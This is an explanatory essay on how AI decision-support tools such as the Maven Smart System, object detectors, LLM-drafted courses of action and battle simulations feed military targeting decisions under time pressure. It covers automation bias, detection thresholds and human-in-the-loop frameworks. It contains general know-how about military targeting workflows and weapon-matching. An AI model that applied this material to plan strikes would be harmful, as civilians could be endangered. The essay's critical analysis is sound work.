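# AI Analysis and Human Judgment in Military Decisions under Time Pressure

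## What a commander decides and how time limits the decision

Military commanders decide where to send forces, what to attack and what risks to accept. They have always had help from scouts, staff officers and maps, and later from computers. Armed forces now also use artificial intelligence (AI) to identify vehicles in drone video, rank possible targets, draft plans and simulate how an enemy might respond. Most of these programs are decision support systems, which analyse information and make recommendations for a person to accept or reject. For example, a program might mark a building on a map as a probable ammunition store, for an officer to confirm or dismiss. A system has a human in the loop if it cannot act until a person approves, as when a missile battery's computer selects an interceptor but waits for the crew to press the launch button.

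Governments that field such software generally say that people still decide on the use of force. The value of that assurance depends on what the decision involves and how long the person has to make it.

### One building, from first report to order

Suppose a drone crew reports armed men carrying crates into a former school at the edge of a contested town. American forces would handle the report through the targeting cycle, the steps from finding a possible target to striking it and assessing the result. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) publicly describes this cycle, and NATO uses a similar one. The American cycle has six phases, which can overlap: the commander's guidance, target development, analysis of the weapons and other means available, the commander's decision, mission planning and execution, and assessment.

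The commander issues guidance at the start of an operation, before the drone crew has seen anything. This guidance sets which targets matter most, how staff must identify them, and who may approve strikes on which targets.

The report then goes to intelligence analysts, who have to establish what the building is. They compare the report with earlier imagery, intercepted radio traffic and accounts from people in the town, and they check the building against the no-strike list of protected places. They also work out what the building does for the enemy. A barracks that houses the crews of a nearby air-defence battery is worth more to an attacker than one that houses clerks. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* states that analysts usually have to infer a target's function because they cannot observe it directly, and that a plausible conclusion "can often entail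 speculation".

If the evidence holds up, the land, air or naval headquarters concerned makes a target nomination, a proposal that the joint force strike the school. Intelligence agencies can object, for example because they are listening to a radio inside and want to continue. Specialists called weaponeers match the building to munitions. They use models to estimate the probability of damage from the building's size, shape and hardness and the height and angle of the weapon's fall. For each type of weapon, they also estimate the harm to nearby civilians and their property. Operations planners find the aircraft, fuel and time slot. A military lawyer, the staff judge advocate, advises on whether the strike would be lawful. A school can become a lawful target when troops live in it and can stop being one when they move out, so the lawyer's advice may be out of date by the evening.

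The commander usually receives a prioritised list of many targets and a briefing on the plan for attacking them, and can approve, reject or amend what is proposed. Staff have already reduced each target's folder to a summary. If the expected civilian harm exceeds a set threshold, the decision goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also rule out making the decision "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process", however good the casualty estimate. After approval, a squadron receives its order, but its crew must still call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the school is no longer a lawful target. After an attack, analysts assess the damage and recommend whether to strike again.

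By the time a commander decides about the school, several people have each condensed what the person before them knew. Commanders relied on other people to select the evidence long before they used AI. Software such as the Maven Smart System, the main US military program for fusing intelligence and managing targets, changes who or what selects it.

### The plan around the strike

A military strike serves a plan, and US Army staffs produce plans through the military decision-making process. The Lightning Press' *Military Decision-making Process (MDMP)*, a publisher's reprint of Army doctrine, describes seven steps. The staff receives the mission, analyses it, develops several courses of action (worked-out plans), tests each against likely enemy moves, compares them, presents them side by side for the commander to approve one, and writes the order.

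A brigade with orders to take the town might consider bombing the school and advancing past it, surrounding it and demanding surrender, or going around the town. Only one of these plans needs the strike, so the choice between plans largely settles whether to bomb the school, and the people making that choice may never have looked at the building. The Center for Army Lessons Learned, which collects the Army's practical experience, warns that errors early in the process become more troublesome as planning continues. If the staff misjudges at the outset which side of town the enemy will defend, every course of action will be based on that mistake, and comparing them carefully will not reveal it.

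### Fact, forecast and worth

To approve the strike, a commander must answer three kinds of question. The first is factual, such as whether the building is a barracks and whether anyone besides soldiers sleeps there. The second is about what will probably follow, such as who will be hurt and how the enemy will respond. The third is whether the strike is worth doing, given the gain, the harm and the risk.

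A question of fact already has an answer when someone asks it, even if nobody on the attacker's side knows it, and more sensors and better analysis can reduce the doubt. For forecasts, CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, separates predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people. Physics determines how far fragments will fly from the school, but whether a family in the cellar will have left by dawn, or whether the enemy will shell the town in retaliation, depends on human choices. CSET finds neither accurate models of such choices nor directly observed data on them. Data about combat are also scarce, and an enemy has good reason to falsify them. According to CSET, no system can remove all the uncertainty from a question such as "What will the enemy do?"

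Two commanders can agree on every fact and forecast and still decide differently because they disagree about which risks are worth taking. The circumstances also affect that judgment. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a commander in a major war may accept a higher risk to civilians and friendly troops to hit weapons of mass destruction quickly, while in a limited operation the same risk may call for slower and more detailed coordination.

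The three kinds of question are harder to keep apart in practice than on paper. One example is how sure a commander must be that the school is a barracks before striking it. Let *p* be the probability that it is, *G* the value of hitting a real barracks and *H* the harm of hitting a shelter full of families by mistake. On average, striking is better than leaving the building alone only if *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, which means that *p* must exceed *H*/(*G* + *H*). A commander who considers the mistake nine times as bad as the success is good needs more than 90 per cent certainty, and one who considers it ninety-nine times as bad needs more than 99 per cent. A report of "barracks, 95 per cent" is therefore not enough to decide on until someone has chosen the ratio of *H* to *G*. If the program's designers set the probability at which the screen turns red, they have already chosen that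 ratio.

Commanders do not calculate this sum, and the law of war imposes separate tests that a favourable average cannot override. The formula also leaves out a third option, to keep watching, which is usually the first option lost when time is short.

### Days, minutes and seconds

A commander planning an air campaign has days to decide. The U.S. Air Force usually develops each daily plan, the air tasking order, over 72 to 96 hours, and has about five under way at once: one being assessed, one being flown, one in production, one in detailed planning and one whose objectives are still being set. Much of the delay arises because ground crews have to prepare aircraft, and aircrews have to plan their missions and fly in from distant airfields. If the school is a permanent barracks, analysts can use those days to watch who comes and goes.

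Aircraft can also hit a target within minutes of the information arriving. The U.S. Air Force's *Contingency and Crisis Execution* (2016) makes this point to correct the misunderstanding that a strike takes at least three or four days. This is dynamic targeting, used for targets that turn up too late for the daily plan. Staff find the target, fix its identity and position, track it, choose a weapon and get approval, engage the target, and assess the result. The Air Force describes a case close to the school, in which analysts watch a building that becomes a target when an important person, group or piece of equipment arrives. If the visitor may leave within the hour, the opportunity to strike may last less than an hour.

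Under time pressure, staff do the same steps in less detail and, where possible, at the same time. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same general rigour but accept that a fleeting target may go forward with a less detailed description, provided the intelligence meets the operational and legal requirements. The U.S. Air Force says planners tend to give less thought to fuse settings and the direction of attack, both of which affect who gets hurt outside the targeted building. It adds that the nearest aircraft may carry the wrong munition and fly without the usual jamming and escort, and that the risks of friendly fire and civilian harm rise.

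Air defence can leave less time still. An anti-ship missile flying at 300 metres a second, somewhat below the speed of sound, reaches a ship about 83 seconds after the ship first detects it at 25 kilometres. Identification, permission to fire and the interceptor's flight all have to fit into that interval. The whole engagement against a mortar shell may last less than half a minute.

Commanders cope with short deadlines partly by deciding beforehand. For fleeting targets, the Joint Chiefs of Staff advise doing as much of the coordination and decision-making as possible in advance, and they want the commander to specify which risks are acceptable so that people on the scene can act on that guidance. An officer with ten minutes, or a missile crew with one, is then largely applying someone else's judgment, made days earlier, about what a whole class of targets is worth. The decision depends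 almost entirely on whether this object belongs to that class, a factual question that they must answer when there is least time to check.

### What hurry does to thinking

Army doctrine has a separate method for decisions during an operation. According to The Lightning Press' *Rapid Decision-Making and Synchronization Process (RDSP)*, leaders use the full planning process to seek the optimal solution and the rapid one to seek a timely and effective solution within the commander's intent. In the rapid process, they skip the formal comparison of courses of action, do much of the analysis in their heads and rely on experience. Even in the full process, a commander with very little time may tell the staff to develop only one course of action.

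Experienced people seem to work this way whether or not a manual tells them to. In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues interviewed fireground commanders about difficult decisions and found that they seldom weighed one option against another. Klein called this the recognition-primed decision. The commander recognizes a situation as a familiar type, and so has a sense of which cues to watch, what to expect next, what is achievable and what the usual response is. The commander then imagines carrying out that response. If it works, the commander gives the order; if it nearly works, the commander adjusts it; if it fails, the commander imagines the next most typical response. The commander considers responses one at a time and can reach a good answer in seconds.

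The method depends on a correct match. A barracks and a school that shelters displaced families can look alike from above, with people arriving at dusk, crates going in and vehicles parked under trees. An officer who has seen ten barracks will tend to mistake the school for another one. Klein and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist far more sceptical of intuition, agreed in a 2009 paper that expert intuition deserves trust where the environment is regular and people have had the chance to learn from feedback. Firefighters learn within minutes whether they read a fire correctly, but officers who approve strikes may never find out who was in the building. Years of service therefore do not guarantee the kind of experience that Klein's model depends on.

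*The 7-Step Model*, an Army study, compared the formal process with a planning method built on Klein's work. It recommended that the Army teach the formal process to junior leaders and adopt the other method alongside it, choosing between them based on experience and familiarity with the situation. Training can supply some of the missing familiarity. The project behind *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* built a desktop course to introduce less experienced Patriot air-defence missile crews to the reasoning experts use to decide whether to engage.

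### Why armies want speed anyway

A slow decision can kill people too. If the crates in the school hold rockets for a launcher that is shelling the next town, each hour of review allows another hour of shelling. The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell commanders to weigh the risk to civilians and friendly forces against the danger of not engaging, and give the example of a newly detected vessel approaching the force with weapons of mass destruction. A side that can find and hit a mobile launcher before it drives away also has an advantage over a side that cannot, and each side expects the other to get faster.

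These reasons justify speed in some cases, but not all. A fixed barracks with no operation waiting on it will still be there tomorrow, and another day of watching may show children going in. It also matters which part of the work gets faster. If software finds in two minutes the imagery that an analyst took two hours to find, the staff can use the time saved to take a second look at the school or to start on the next target. A commander under pressure to produce targets will be tempted to move on to the next one.

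### Relying on a machine too much or too little

A person who receives a machine's advice can rely on it too much or too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) sets out the standard terms, including automation bias, which means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. For example, a targeting officer might stop opening the images behind a program's nominations because the last fifty were right.

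Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. A commission error is acting on wrong machine advice. For example, an officer might pass a school on as a target because the program labeled it a barracks. An omission error is failing to act or check because the machine raised no alert. For example, a radar operator might ignore a missile's odd track because the system has not flagged it.

Algorithm aversion is rejecting machine advice that is better than one's own judgment. For example, an analyst might see a program mistake a tractor for a tank once and overrule it from then on, despite its better record. Kahn and colleagues point out that someone with automation bias, who over-trusts a system, cannot at the same time be averse to it, but someone without that bias need not be averse either.

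That leaves room for calibrated reliance, which means trusting a system as far as its accuracy in the present conditions warrants. For example, an operator might accept a program's vehicle identifications over open desert but want a second sensor to check them over a snow-covered town. This is difficult in war because CSET warns that AI systems tend to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data, and war constantly produces such settings. To adjust their trust, operators need to know how the program has performed lately, in this weather and against this enemy's decoys. They can learn that from training and honest records of past errors, but they can hardly learn it in the 83 seconds before a missile arrives.

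## How AI systems sift intelligence, propose options and run simulations

How far an officer should trust a program depends partly on how it produces its results. Sifting intelligence, proposing courses of action and simulating them are separate tasks, but each can feed the next. If a detector mislabels a school as a barracks, the mistake can become an enemy symbol on a planner's map and then an enemy company in a simulation. By that stage, nobody is checking whether the building was identified correctly.

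### From imagery to a ranked list

The Maven Smart System grew out of a shortage of analysts. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think-tank CSIS, cites a 2022 estimate by the satellite company Maxar that one person would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to use AI for this kind of work. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over. "Maven" now refers to the whole program, including the image-recognition models, while the Maven Smart System is the software people use to view and act on the models' output. Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reported that more than 100,000 people were using the software by September 2026, twice as many as in January.

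Well before a drone takes off, people label vehicles, buildings and other objects in thousands of images, and engineers use those labels to train a detector to find similar objects in new images. The NGA, the US agency for mapping and satellite intelligence, planned to spend more than $700 million on labelling, according to its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. Labellers make mistakes, and the categories people choose also limit what the detector can identify. An ordinary detector trained with labels for military trucks and cars but none for bread vans will either miss a bread van or classify it as something else.

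The detector scans live drone or satellite images and gives each object it finds a category and a confidence score. If the score reaches the cut-off that people have chosen, a yellow box appears around the object on the user's screen. The detector can miss a real target or mark a harmless object, and the balance between those errors depends on the cut-off.

The software then puts detections on one map with radar returns, intercepted signals, written reports and database entries. According to CSIS, US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and the number has grown since. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that staff used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting such data and 3 per cent analysing it. Matching data from different sources introduces new errors. A radio signal from the house next door may be linked to the school, or two reports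 may look like independent confirmation when both came from the same informant. Somebody has to decide how close in time and place two reports must be to be treated as describing the same object, and which database takes precedence when entries conflict.

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how users can next ask for a list of targets of a given type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and have the system rank them by strategic importance. The commander, or whoever turned the commander's guidance into a scoring rule, decides what counts as important, since sensors cannot measure it. An error in the guidance or the rule can move the school up the list even if every fact about the building is right.

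When a user selects a target, the software compares the aircraft and other weapons that could strike it. Public demonstrations show it comparing them by time to strike, distance and fuel, according to CSIS, and a recommendation algorithm can rank them. Al-Monitor (2026) describes a Pentagon official demonstrating how Maven turns an observed threat into a set of options for a commander. Officials call the result a course of action, but they use the term more narrowly than a brigade staff would. It covers which unit attacks, from which direction and with which munition, but not alternatives such as going around a town. A ranking based only on time, distance and fuel would favour the nearest aircraft even if its bomb were larger than necessary.

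The request then goes up the chain of command for approval, and after the strike, analysts record the damage in the same system. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) follows the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps as it developed the software in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Users could choose which detection algorithms to run, so a person who picked the wrong one may be partly responsible for a bad detection. Probasco found that a targeting cell of about 20 people could match the performance of an Iraq war cell of more than 2,000. Army leaders hoped eventually to choose or dismiss a thousand targets in an hour. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per target.

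### The language model inside Maven

A large language model, added later, lets people ask Maven questions in ordinary sentences, where they previously had to use menus and filters. Palantir connects the model to Maven through software called the Artificial Intelligence Platform. CSIS lists tools for analysing uploaded documents, building assistants with access to a unit's own information, and looking up the rules on sharing intelligence with allies. A former technology chief for Maven told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models can also find patterns over time in thousands of detections, and help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop possible courses of action.

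Published accounts differ on how close this comes to choosing targets. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* describes Claude, the Anthropic model that Maven used at the time, as a sophisticated interface that helped to synchronise other modules and did not directly recommend targets. It adds that Maven could already fuse data and assess damage before it had a language model. Klare writes that commanders could use the combined system to generate and rank target lists. Both accounts can be true, because an interface can affect which targets an officer sees. Suppose an officer types, "Which buildings near the bridge are most likely to house troops?" Other software may hold the detections, but the language model turns the question into a search and the results into an answer. If it interprets "near" as 500 metres when the officer meant two kilometres, the answer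 could omit a barracks, and nothing on the screen would show the omission. The officer has also limited the search by asking about troops and not about signs of families.

Maven has since stopped using Claude. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms against using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon ordered its suppliers to remove it. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that by September 2026 Maven had been off Claude for months, and that its users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok much faster (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Palantir's technology chief said the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Popularity and speed don't measure accuracy, and analysts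 who have learned where one model tends to go wrong have to learn this again for the next.

### Where to set the cut-off

A detector marks an object only if its score reaches a cut-off called the confidence threshold. Suppose a day's imagery contains 10,000 objects, 100 of them rocket launchers. With a loose threshold, the detector finds 90 launchers but wrongly marks 2 per cent of the other objects, producing 198 false alarms. With a strict threshold, it finds only 60 launchers but wrongly marks 0.2 per cent of the other objects, producing about 20 false alarms.

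| Setting | Launchers found | Launchers missed | False alarms | Share of boxes that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose threshold, 100 launchers | 90 | 10 | 198 | 31% |
| Strict threshold, 100 launchers | 60 | 40 | 20 | 75% |
| Strict threshold, 10 launchers | 6 | 4 | 20 | 23% |

*What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) defines the false negative rate as the share of real targets that the detector misses, and the false discovery rate as the share of its detections that are wrong. Moving from the loose threshold to the strict one raises the false negative rate from 10 to 40 per cent and lowers the false discovery rate from 69 to 25 per cent.

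The last row uses the same detector and threshold as the row above, but the enemy has withdrawn most of its launchers. As a result, the share of boxes that are right falls from three in four to fewer than one in four. An officer who learned to trust the boxes in the first week of a campaign could be badly wrong to do so by the fourth.

The threshold also determines how long checking takes. At one minute per box, people need almost five hours at the loose setting in the example and 80 minutes at the strict one. A unit with an hour to spare may choose the strict setting because of its staffing, and so accept 40 missed launchers without discussing whether that is acceptable.

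Strict detection settings do more harm when targets are camouflaged. *Real-Time On-Drone Hyperspectral Anomaly Detection for Wilderness Search and Rescue* (2026) tested drone software that flags objects whose light differs from their surroundings, including in wavelengths that an ordinary camera does not separate. At a strict setting, 98.6 per cent of the objects it flagged were real. At a looser setting, the figure fell to 85.7 per cent, and the software still found only 35.4 per cent of the objects present. The strict setting could suppress camouflaged objects, which are one of the main reasons for using such a sensor. Armies hide their most valuable equipment most carefully, so a strict setting may remove the objects a commander most wants to find.

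Developers often pick the detection threshold that gives the best overall score on a benchmark. *SULAND v2* (2026), a study of landmine detection from drones and ground robots, argues that users should instead set it according to the risk in each application. A deminer who misses a mine may die, while a false alarm leads to another inspection. In a strike, a false alarm can be the worse error, so the same detector should use one threshold for deciding where to send another drone and a much stricter standard for nominating a target.

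### Drafting a course of action

Researchers at the US Army's research laboratory introduced COA-GPT, an early example of a language model that drafts plans, in 2024. A commander gives it the mission, forces and terrain as text or images. The prompt also contains military doctrine, so the model doesn't need retraining. It returns courses of action within seconds, according to the summary in *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025), and the commander can ask for changes. COA-GPT ran on GPT-4 Turbo, which is now several generations old, so its particular mistakes are weak evidence about current systems. The basic method is still in use: a general model is given doctrine and the situation, then asked for plans.

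Park, Shim and Kim set out a fuller design in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (April 2026). Two of the three work for South Korea's defence ministry and its defence research agency. The paper does not test the proposed system, but it follows the steps of ordinary staff planning closely enough to show where errors could enter.

A language model first extracts the tasks and purpose from the higher headquarters' order. In an example from Park and colleagues, a battalion has to take Hill 500 and a road called Route 1. The model must also infer tasks that the order leaves out, such as securing the way to the hill. Park and colleagues want the highest precision at this stage because later stages build on it. A model could identify every stated task and still misunderstand the order's purpose, for example by planning to destroy a bridge that the following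 brigade needs.

Other software builds a map of the ground from layers for high points, rivers, roads and obstacles, and adds the weather. To place enemy units, it starts with a template from the enemy's doctrine, which might put command posts on high ground along the main line of attack and artillery behind hills. It adjusts the template to fit the real terrain and adds any units that scouts or sensors have found. A generative model then estimates where the remaining units are. The map shows observed units with solid lines and estimated ones with dashed lines.

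A tired reader can easily forget what a dashed line means. The estimates also depend on the enemy following its own manuals. An enemy that knows this can put its guns somewhere else, and the better the software has learned the doctrine, the more confidence it will assign to the wrong positions.

With the map complete, the planner combines routes, forces and timings into several options. Any planner has to discard almost all the possible combinations. If each of three companies can take one of four routes at one of six start times, there are already 13,824, before counting artillery, feints or responses to enemy moves. Park and colleagues' claim that, with good data, current AI can generate all possible courses of action is therefore too strong. People choose the rule for discarding combinations, and a commander who sees three finished plans is unlikely to notice that choice.

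A draft also has to be physically possible, and a language model working alone can write a plan that sends a vehicle through a river or fires more shells than a battery has. In *IFPV*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) divided the work among several programs built on language models. One explores routes, one assesses the situation, and one writes the combined plan. Fixed rules check the plan against hard limits such as weapon range and ammunition, and any part that fails goes back for another attempt. In the team's simulator, this system raised mission success by 19.4 per cent and cut the cost of operations by 41.7 per cent compared with asking one language model for a whole plan in a single step.

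The single-step planner was a weak baseline, so the result is mainly evidence that checking and revising plans helps. The check also covers only the rules it was given, so a plan to shell the school would pass a test of range and ammunition even with children inside.

Finally, the system compares the options and recommends one. Suppose plan A has an 80 per cent chance of success and would mean losing 15 per cent of the force, while plan B has a 70 per cent chance and would mean losing 5 per cent. If the score is the chance of success minus *w* times the losses, A scores 80 − 15*w* and B scores 70 − 5*w*. Plan A scores higher when *w* is below 1, and plan B when it is above 1. The software can calculate both scores, but it cannot determine the right value of *w*, which expresses how much the commander is willing to lose. Neither score accounts for civilians unless someone adds a term for them.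 *WARBENCH* (2026) warns that optimising plans for enemy casualties or captured ground risks repeating the mistakes of past wars of attrition. Military exercises have begun to test how plans from these systems compare with those of human staffs.

### Simulating the fight

To estimate figures such as the 80 per cent for plan A, planners run the plan in a simulation. Older simulations follow explicit rules. According to Park and colleagues, simulations of large formations divide the map into hexagons or squares and give each unit an index of combat power based on its weapons and type. Simulations of smaller battles may represent individual vehicles. Some models also account for leadership, morale and training.

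Rules are easy to inspect, and the results can depend heavily on them. Suppose an attacker has a combat power of 200 and a defender on a hill has 80. If the high-ground rule doubles the defender's combat power to 160, the attack succeeds, but if it triples it to 240, the attack fails. An analyst chose that multiplier, perhaps based on battles fought decades ago with different weapons.

The enemy in such a simulation often follows a script. Huang and colleagues argue that testing a plan against an opponent that cannot adapt may be little more than target practice. They built an opponent that predicts where the attacker's most important vehicles and aircraft will go and moves its defences accordingly. It suppressed the attacking side 31.8 per cent more than a conventional rule-based opponent did. A plan that looks sound against a scripted enemy may therefore fail against one that reacts. The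 designers still had to decide which units were important and give them extra weight in training. Being harder to beat also does not necessarily make the simulated opponent more like the real enemy.

In reinforcement learning, an agent plays a simulated battle many times and adjusts its behaviour to earn a higher reward. It may discover tactics that no scriptwriter considered. But Huang and colleagues note that what it learns is often tied to the simulator, and it may perform poorly once someone introduces a new weapon or a different deployment. People also choose the reward, and one that counts only destroyed tanks does not train the agent to preserve its own force or leave a road open for refugees.

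Language models can play the adversary in a more open-ended way. The designers give the model a role, a situation and perhaps the enemy's doctrine, and ask what it would do. Other software turns the answer into moves. *WGSR-Bench* (2025) built an agent in which the language model sets objectives and fixed rules carry them out. The models available in 2025 did poorly, and the study described their strategic reasoning as being at an early stage, though newer models may be better.

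Language models have the advantage of being able to respond to a bluff, a ceasefire offer or a move outside the rulebook. Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, see value in the unexpected scenarios these models produce, since real adversaries do not always behave logically. Such scenarios suit training, where an officer can benefit from a surprise that will probably never happen. A forecast also needs an estimate of how probable the surprise is, and a model can write a convincing enemy general without a sound basis for that estimate. Separate studies have examined how language models behave when they play national leaders in a crisis.

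Faster simulation does not correct a wrong assumption about what the enemy will do. Suppose a computer simulates plan A 1,000 times and the plan succeeds in 800 runs, with a statistical margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. In every run the enemy stays and defends the town. Intelligence officers think there is a 30 per cent chance that it will withdraw and counterattack from the flank, in which case the plan would have only a 20 per cent chance of success. On those figures, the overall chance of success is 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20, or 62 per cent. Running the simulation 100,000 times would shrink the margin to a quarter of a point but leave the answer 18 points too high. The staff would do better to spend the saved time considering what else the enemy might do and simulating that too. Park and colleagues' design, which tests friendly plans against the most likely enemy course of action,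 would not prompt them to do so.

### Weaknesses that all three share

All of these programs depend on records that may be out of date. On 28 February 2026, an American missile struck a girls' school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 170 people. Defense One and Klare both report that a preliminary investigation found that the building had once been part of a military base, that a fence had separated it from the base by 2016, and that US intelligence records did not reflect the change. Officials attributed the strike to human error and said that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. Still, any software that relied on the same record would have had the same wrong information. A live map makes such errors harder to notice because it may show an aircraft's position from two seconds ago beside a building label that is ten years old. Using that label, planning software would route troops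 around a base that no longer exists, and a simulation would place soldiers there.

Programs also do worse in conditions that differ from their training. According to Bloomberg figures carried by Nordot in 2024, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven's software managed about 60 per cent, and 30 per cent in snow. Those figures are old, and NGA now says it has brought its models up to or beyond human performance, but changes in conditions still cause errors. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (2026) reports that a drone's person detector, with thresholds set at one location, produced between 1.7 and 3.4 times the intended number of false alarms at others.

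The landmine detectors in *SULAND v2* missed more mines in unfamiliar conditions, and the study warns that a detector can raise few false alarms while still missing too many mines. An operator who checks only the boxes on the screen could spot false alarms but would not notice the missed mines. Soldiers can sometimes detect such a decline. Probasco describes troops who noticed that an algorithm had got worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it, but they were on an exercise, with the developers at hand.

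Language models produce fluent text that may be false. CSET warns that they can present incorrect information confidently, invent justifications and make users more willing to accept a bad recommendation. Johansson and Riihonen found that Microsoft's Copilot, then based on GPT-4 Turbo, summarised military documents well but gave different answers to the same questions on different days. Models have improved a great deal since. Manson told NPR (2026) that people had assured her such errors could be kept well under control, and she said that claim needed continual testing. A summary can also mislead without inventing anything. If the model turns "possible barracks, score 0.6" into "a barracks north of the bridge", an officer reading the summary can't tell that the identification was uncertain.

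The last weakness is that many detectors give poorly calibrated confidence scores. In a well-calibrated detector, about 90 per cent of the detections that score 0.9 are right. In *Shortcut Learning in a Public Grape Disease Dataset* (2026), a crop-disease detector wrongly reported a virus in 1,408 of 5,156 negative images with a confidence above 0.5, and in 744 with a confidence above 0.7. Raising the threshold removed some of these errors but also lost correct detections. Engineers can adjust scores to match accuracy better, but this does not improve the detector itself. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an experiment on foggy street scenes where such an adjustment improved the scores, but the fog still made the detector worse at locating objects.

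People can check a detector's scores by going back through the images and counting how often it was right. The 80 per cent for plan A is harder to check because it is the share of simulated battles won with that plan, and the army will fight the real battle only once.

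## Arguments about which parts of a decision a machine can take

Software can now help at every step from a drone image to a recommended plan. Theorists who ask how much of that help a commander should accept have divided the decision in different ways, and so they put the boundary between person and machine in different places.

### Four stages, each automated to its own degree

An influential framework for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far, comes from engineering psychology, the study of how people work with machines. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides these functions into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and acting on it. Designers can set each stage anywhere between fully manual and fully automatic. A drone might search the town by itself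 while an analyst decides, without automated help, what the school is.

The phrase "human in the loop" doesn't specify how much of a decision the human makes. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes THAAD, an American system that intercepts ballistic missiles, as having fairly high automation in the first three stages and low automation only in the last. A person controls the launch after the machine has done most of the analysis and decision-making. A headquarters where officers study the evidence for an hour before approving a strike also has a human in the loop, but its officers do far more of the deciding.

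Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo turned the framework into a rule for military command. Designers can automate gathering and analysis to a very high level, but should keep decision automation moderate unless they can guarantee perfect reliability, which they rarely can. "Moderate" means that a person takes part in the steps leading to the decision and also makes it. This is because an information display is in some sense "neutral" about the best choice and leaves the raw data in view, so the user still has to work out what each option is worth. A recommendation already includes that judgment, and its user may stop looking for options it leaves out.

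They support the rule with a 2007 experiment by Rovira and colleagues, in which participants had to pick the most dangerous enemy unit in a simulated battle and choose a friendly unit to engage it. In one condition the software listed possible pairings with facts such as the distance between the units. In the others it ranked all the pairings, showed the top three, or showed only the best. Correct recommendations improved accuracy more than the plain list did and also saved time. When the software was wrong, accuracy fell sharply with all three kinds of recommendation but not with the plain list. The drop was larger when the software was right 80 per cent of the time than when it was right 60 per cent, probably because users of the more reliable software had less reason to doubt it.

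The experiment found that recommendations help when they are right and do harm when they are wrong. The rule is one way to settle that trade-off, but an army that gets mostly right recommendations, and can tolerate the wrong ones, might reasonably automate further than the rule allows. The experimenters also knew the correct answer to every trial, whereas nobody knows the correct answer about the school. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study automation in complex workplaces, agree with other critics that models built on stages of information processing may not describe how operators behave in real systems.

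The experiment poses a difficulty for the four-stage model itself. The mildest recommendation showed every pairing and differed from the plain list mainly by ranking the pairings by priority, yet it misled people when the order was wrong. Many targeting programs treat ranking as part of analysis, the stage that the rule would automate almost completely.

### Prediction for machines, judgment for people

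Economists have proposed dividing decisions by kind of question rather than by stage of work. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) argues that recent AI makes prediction cheaper. Prediction here means using available information to fill in missing information, so it includes both recognising a tank in a blurred photograph and estimating where the tank will be tomorrow. Judgment means deciding what each possible outcome is worth. Of the commander's three kinds of question about the school, the machine would answer those about facts and forecasts, and a person would decide whether the strike is worth doing.

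In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) used an economic argument to conclude that relying more on AI in war makes people more important. When a good gets cheaper, demand rises for whatever people use with it. If the price of bread falls, for example, people buy more butter. Similarly, because AI makes prediction easier, it raises the value of good data and clear judgment, which are both scarce in war.

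*Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) makes an earlier version of the argument, about what happens inside an army. Suppose a staff used to find ten possible barracks a week and software now finds a thousand. Someone has to decide how much harm to accept for each. People can make a thousand separate decisions, or make one decision in advance and have the software apply it a thousand times. Goldfarb and Lindsay say that deciding in advance works if people can define precisely when to take which action, and that it tends to concentrate power at the top. If the right answer depends on local detail, junior personnel have to make more of the value judgments, and need to understand the politics of the war and the quality of the data.

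Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military tasks by how plentiful the data are and how hard the judgment is. Machines have the advantage when data are plentiful and goals are settled, as in logistics and administration, while people have it when data are sparse and goals are disputed, as in strategy and command. Intelligence and planning combine plentiful data with difficult judgment, and for these tasks they want people to guide and audit the software. They consider it risky to automate tasks with clear goals but poor data, and give a targeting error as an example. According to Georgia Tech, where Lindsay later worked, their civilian example of conditions that favour automation is the mining company Rio Tinto's self-driving trucks, which run on well-mapped routes with abundant traffic data and need little human help unless something blocks the road. In war, an enemy would deliberately try to create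 such obstacles.

*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) makes a similar distinction in military terms. Command sets the intent and limits of a mission, control is the local execution, and a commander can share control with machines while keeping command. In the paper's example, a commander puts machines at risk to evacuate a wounded soldier. That case is easy because losing a robot matters little compared with saving a life. In a strike on the school, local execution would include noticing that the soldiers had moved out and families had moved in, and a mistake about that could defeat the commander's intent.

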